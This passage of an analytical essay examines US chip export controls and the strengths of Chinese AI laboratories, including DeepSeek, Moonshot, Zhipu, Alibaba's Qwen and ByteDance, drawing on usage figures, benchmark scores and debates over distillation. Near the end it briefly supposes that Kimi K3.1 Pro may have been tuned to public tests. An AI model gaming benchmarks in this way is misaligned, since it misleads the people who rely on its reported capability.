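The simplest argument for the controls is that Chinese laboratories complain of too few chips and that their attempts to work around the shortage have drawbacks. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model after R1, and that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to generate most of its models' output. The controls also leave Chinese companies less computing power for deploying models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep the more important advantage because it owned far more chips for applying AI across its economy.

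R1's success doesn't refute this. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, on H800s, which the later rules banned from sale to China, so R1 is weak evidence of what a laboratory could do with only the chips those rules permitted.

A better objection is that the controls explain only part of the shortage. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to China's main AI conference, finds that the most advanced Chinese models are still trained largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips outside China. Some of the chips inside China have stood unused. ChinaTalk describes reports since early 2024 of idle computing centres at the same time as laboratories could not get enough compute. A thousand chips in each of ten cities can't easily do the work of ten thousand in one building, because the links between cities are slower. Better planning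 in China could have prevented some of this waste under the same American rules.

Other observers think the controls make China stronger by forcing it to economise and to build its own chips. Participants at Li's meeting saw two ways forward, making models cheaper or adding hardware and parameters, and said the restrictions left China only the first (the English version softens this to "the primary option"). They added that when China breaks through in a field the United States has closed to it, that field becomes fiercely competitive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese laboratories later published, and notes that some laboratories have begun to train models on domestic chips.

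NPR (2025) puts Chinese state spending on technological self-sufficiency at more than $200 billion, and quotes someone in the industry who thinks the friction with Washington has been good for Chinese chipmakers. Cui cites Morgan Stanley estimates that China supplied about 34% of its own AI chips in 2024, up from less than 10% in 2020, and may supply 82% in 2027.

A rising domestic share can be misleading, however, because the share also rises when imports fall. Suppose China uses 100 units of computing power, 34 of them domestic. If domestic output grows to 46 while imports fall from 66 to 10, the domestic share rises to 82%, but the total falls to 56. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, accept that individual Chinese chips have improved a great deal, but find the supply too small and too fragmented for training frontier models. China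 was also subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, so the controls did not cause all of the industry's growth.

The argument from efficiency has a similar weakness. What a laboratory can do depends roughly on its compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. When DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training, an American laboratory with ten times the chips can adopt it and still have ten times the effective compute. Participants at the meeting themselves said that developers of closed models could copy everything open ones did. A method does narrow the gap if it makes up for a handicap only Chinese laboratories have, such as the H800's slow links, and Allen partly accepts that such gains count against the controls.

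On the evidence so far, the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories more than they have helped them. Scarcity has improved the laboratories' engineering, but they still ask for more chips. Asia Society's visitors concluded that the shortage is now "a managed condition rather than a crisis", and that part of the burden is the time engineers spend adapting models to domestic chips. That burden should shrink as the chips and their software improve. The balance could therefore change in the 2030s if Chinese factories by then make good chips in large numbers and owe much of their growth to customers who could not buy from Nvidia.

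The decision to sell the H200 makes the trade-off more immediate, because each chip sold eases a Chinese laboratory's shortage but also takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, and so about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. If he is right, H200 sales would give Chinese laboratories computing power they could not get at home for years, and the United States would gain little by protecting Nvidia's market from a rival so far behind.

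## What he sees as the strengths of the Chinese laboratories

Li has made only a few brief recorded judgements of individual Chinese laboratories. According to Geopolitechs, he said at the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026 that Zhipu had been strong in coding and in research on long-horizon agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. He also said that Alibaba Cloud had long been strong with business customers. He had reason to be polite, since he was questioning guests from both companies and Zhipu co-hosted the summit.

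No assessment by Li of Moonshot, ByteDance or DeepSeek has been found. He and Zhang Xiaojun apparently discussed DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in their podcast episode of 24 December 2025, but the machine transcript is too garbled at that point to show what he thought. In a clearer passage near the start, a speaker urges Chinese technology companies to buy more chips and give young researchers more chances to use them. The speaker is probably Li, because he made much the same appeal on the panel seventeen days later. The appeal suggests that he sees young researchers as a strength that Chinese laboratories underuse.

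### Open-weight models

Li opened the panel by saying 2025 had brought "explosive growth" in Chinese open-source models and in coding. Usage figures from the following summer support him on open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most used models by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese open-weight models. The five came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad.

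Tokens measure how much people use a model, but not what they pay for it. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. If those hard queries cost twenty times as much as the easy ones, they would bring in slightly more than half the revenue. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also doubt whether the Chinese laboratories' ways of making money from open models will last.

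Two recent releases were less open at first. According to Willison (2026), Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its parameters, which it promised to do by 4 November. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 later that month without releasing the parameters straight away.

### Moonshot

In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, Yang says a new company could overtake OpenAI through "tech vision", meaning its leader must be able to make technical judgements and act on them decisively.

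Yang gave two examples in his talk at AGI-Next, which ChinaTalk summarises. One was Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, which Moonshot trained using Muon, an existing method for working out how to adjust the parameters after each error. Yang said this doubled what the model learned per token. By the formula for training compute given earlier, halving the tokens a model needs also halves the compute.

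The other example, Kimi Linear, changes attention, the mechanism that relates each token to those before it. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation for attention in the standard design, but about ten times as much in a linear design. Yang reported that Kimi Linear ran six to ten times faster and did better on long tasks.

Moonshot's results in 2026 were the strongest of any Chinese laboratory for which independent scores are available. In July it released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to then, according to CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding. This result covers only one kind of programming, which produces the parts of a website that users see and click.

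K3.1 Pro did well on a broader measure that autumn. Willison gives Artificial Analysis' scores for it and four American models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 |

These scores appear to come from the index before its October revision, after which K3.1 Pro ranked only twelfth. The model was also expensive for a Chinese one. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5.

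### Zhipu

Tang Jie told Li's panel how Zhipu came to focus on coding. In 2023 it was among the first Chinese companies to build a chatbot, but by the time the chatbot launched, around August or September, a dozen large models were on the market. None attracted as many users as expected. Tang concluded that chat alone did not solve real problems, and that DeepSeek's arrival had ended the contest over chatbots. After intense internal debates at the start of 2025, Zhipu bet on coding.

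In his keynote, Tang described the alternative as AI that researches a subject and writes long reports. Zhipu kept doing that work but put coding, reasoning and agents first, and combined them in GLM-4.5, released on 28 July 2025. Users then asked the model to write a complete version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt, and the results were full of bugs. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments in which a computer could check whether code worked, and using them for reinforcement learning. Tang said later versions scored very well on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software.

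The bet has paid off commercially. KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* credits coding with lifting Z.ai's reputation and revenue. People familiar with the company's finances told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that it had become the largest Chinese model developer by annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing subscriptions and contracts. Its market value peaked at HK$1.3 trillion (about $166 billion), though that figure also reflected what investors hoped it would earn.

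There is less evidence on the models themselves. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* recommends GLM-5.3 for coding and tool use. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* places GLM-5.2 among the world's top open models and says it can take in up to a million tokens at once. However, the city has an interest in promoting a local company. No independent score has been found that compares a GLM-5 model with the leading American models of the same date.

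Li's praise for Zhipu therefore holds up as a comparison with other Chinese laboratories. GLM-4.5 had already been out for more than five months, so his praise was hardly a prediction. His expectation that Zhipu would have a "Claude moment" in 2026 was riskier, and the company's revenue from coding is the best evidence for it.

### Alibaba's Qwen

Li praised Alibaba's cloud business, which also shapes the Qwen models. Lin Junyang told the summit that Alibaba Cloud's customers were so varied that his team also built supporting tools, such as filters for unsafe content.

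Requests from outside the company also influenced the models. Lin's team had made a 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments, and released it after a younger colleague argued that students with little compute needed it to finish their degrees. Phone makers then asked for a model between that size and the 7-billion-parameter version. After Korean developers told Lin that Qwen understood no Korean, the team added more languages, and Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects.

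A strong position with Chinese businesses may bring in less money than the same position in the United States. Lin said that American companies were using enormous numbers of tokens for coding and that China did not yet have demand on this scale. Yao Shunyu of Tencent added that businesses would pay a premium only for the best model. If one model gets nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks right and another gets five, someone has to find and fix the second model's mistakes.

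Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. Turing Post recommends Qwen3.8 for coding and for work that combines text with images, but no independent score comparing it with that month's leading American models has been found. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen has had the "Claude moment" Li expected.

### ByteDance

Participants at the January 2025 meeting thought ByteDance and DeepSeek had similar research cultures and very good businesses to fund them. ByteDance had its apps, and DeepSeek had High-Flyer's trading profits. The participants thought a research culture could not last without such a business.

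An insider's account in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* makes the two cultures sound less alike. ByteDance's AI department, Seed, spent 2024 trying to match OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by its own standards had succeeded by December. DeepSeek's success then convinced the team that its model wasn't good enough. ByteDance had the money to change course quickly, and by early 2025 the whole department had followed DeepSeek into working on reinforcement learning and a reasoning model of its own.

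ByteDance's clearest strengths since then have been money and users. In *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race*, Guan, Qu and Wang (2026) attribute the company's lead to billions spent on chips, the pursuit of top talent and its social media apps' huge audience. Its chatbot Doubao had 172 million monthly users in 2025, and the company had 37.5% of China's market for models sold as an online service, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025).

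The research firm iResearch (2026) published an index of daily use for April 2026 that gives ByteDance 477, Alibaba 240, Tencent 229 and DeepSeek 213. By iResearch's definition, the scores of the eight companies listed should average 100, but they average 200, so the firm seems to have added 100 to each. If so, ByteDance had about 2.7 times as many daily users as Alibaba, rather than twice as many.

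Yao told the panel that the number of daily users of a consumer product often has no positive relation to the model's intelligence, and sometimes has a negative one. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, says in KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* that ByteDance's video model Seedance was the first in the world to be truly useful for commercial production. He was describing his own company's product, and no independent score for ByteDance's latest models was found.

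### DeepSeek

According to the notes of the January 2025 meeting in Cosmia Nebula, participants thought DeepSeek had succeeded partly because it concentrated on language, which they considered the main source of intelligence, and gave up other work such as multimodality. They also thought a follower could catch up more easily in reasoning models than in multimodal work, because the design of reasoning models had changed little. They said R1 had caught up quickly partly because the task was not especially hard. DeepSeek's choice of target may therefore explain some of the success that people credit to its culture.

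DeepSeek's staff were mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. One participant thought the company showed that a close-knit group could improve together. Participants doubted that a rival could destroy the company's advantage by hiring away one person. They considered culture its main strength, and said Liang Wenfeng put progress in AI ahead of money.

A similar account appears in a transcript of a meeting with investors, which circulated in the industry without DeepSeek's confirmation. In it, Liang says that a shared vision holds the company together, without performance targets or formal organisation, and admits that this has disadvantages too. Even if the transcript is genuine, Liang had reason to present his company favourably, because he wanted the investors' money.

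DeepSeek has stayed focused on language models. In April 2026 iResearch still described them as its core strength, while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent covered language, speech, images and video. Despite this narrower range, DeepSeek came fourth in daily use. In January 2026 Caixin Global's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026) judged that none of DeepSeek's later releases had matched R1's impact. DeepSeek has since released V4, which Turing Post recommends for reasoning over long texts and for agents. A later model could be much better than R1 and still cause less of a shock, because R1 had already changed what people expected of Chinese laboratories.

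### Proven directions and test scores

When Li asked the panel how Chinese research culture compared with that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Yao said that Chinese laboratories prefer work they know can succeed. Once someone has shown that pretraining works, he said, they are confident of mastering it within months, but they invest far less in long-term memory or in models that keep learning after release, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He also said they care too much about test scores. He made an exception for DeepSeek, which he said asked what the right thing to do was instead of chasing rankings. His praise is somewhat more credible because DeepSeek competes with his employer, Tencent.

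The exception applies only to test scores. R1 followed a direction that OpenAI's o1 had already proved, so it fits Yao's first criticism well. Moonshot's large-scale use of Muon and its Kimi Linear design are technical achievements, but both make known kinds of training and models more efficient. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 is a somewhat bolder experiment. Willison describes it as the company's first looped transformer, a variant of the standard language-model design that uses the same layers more than once in its calculations.

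The evidence on test scores is mixed. Zhipu improved GLM-4.5 after users complained about a game, which is the attention to real use that Yao wanted. But K3.1 Pro fell well down the ranking when Artificial Analysis added more private questions to its index. The model may have been tuned to public tests, or it may have been weaker at the harder tasks added at the same time.

### Distillation

American companies attribute Chinese results to distillation from American models. In a conversation with Kai-Fu Lee published by NetEase, the interviewer recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. By July 2026, American companies wanted Washington to regulate the practice. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) replies that distillation alone can't explain the Chinese results.

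Chan's reply fits what participants at the January 2025 meeting said about R1. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without example solutions to imitate, and its chains of reasoning grew longer during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning examples generated with an earlier internal model and the rest came from the data for its own model V3. DeepSeek was therefore distilling its own models, a normal technique that involves no copying from a competitor. OpenAI's outputs could still have entered the training data at some earlier stage.

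K3 ranked first in front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is further evidence that imitation is not the full explanation, since a model that only copied either one would be unlikely to beat it. Distillation may still have helped, because a laboratory can learn from several American models and then improve on them with reinforcement learning.

Li credits Chinese teams with excellent engineering and says they benefit from knowing that a method works. He compares this to a moon landing, which is hardest the first time. A team could gain this advantage without access to the outputs of American models, whereas distillation depends on continued access to them. If American companies manage to cut off that access, the speed of later Chinese releases should show how much the laboratories had relied on it.
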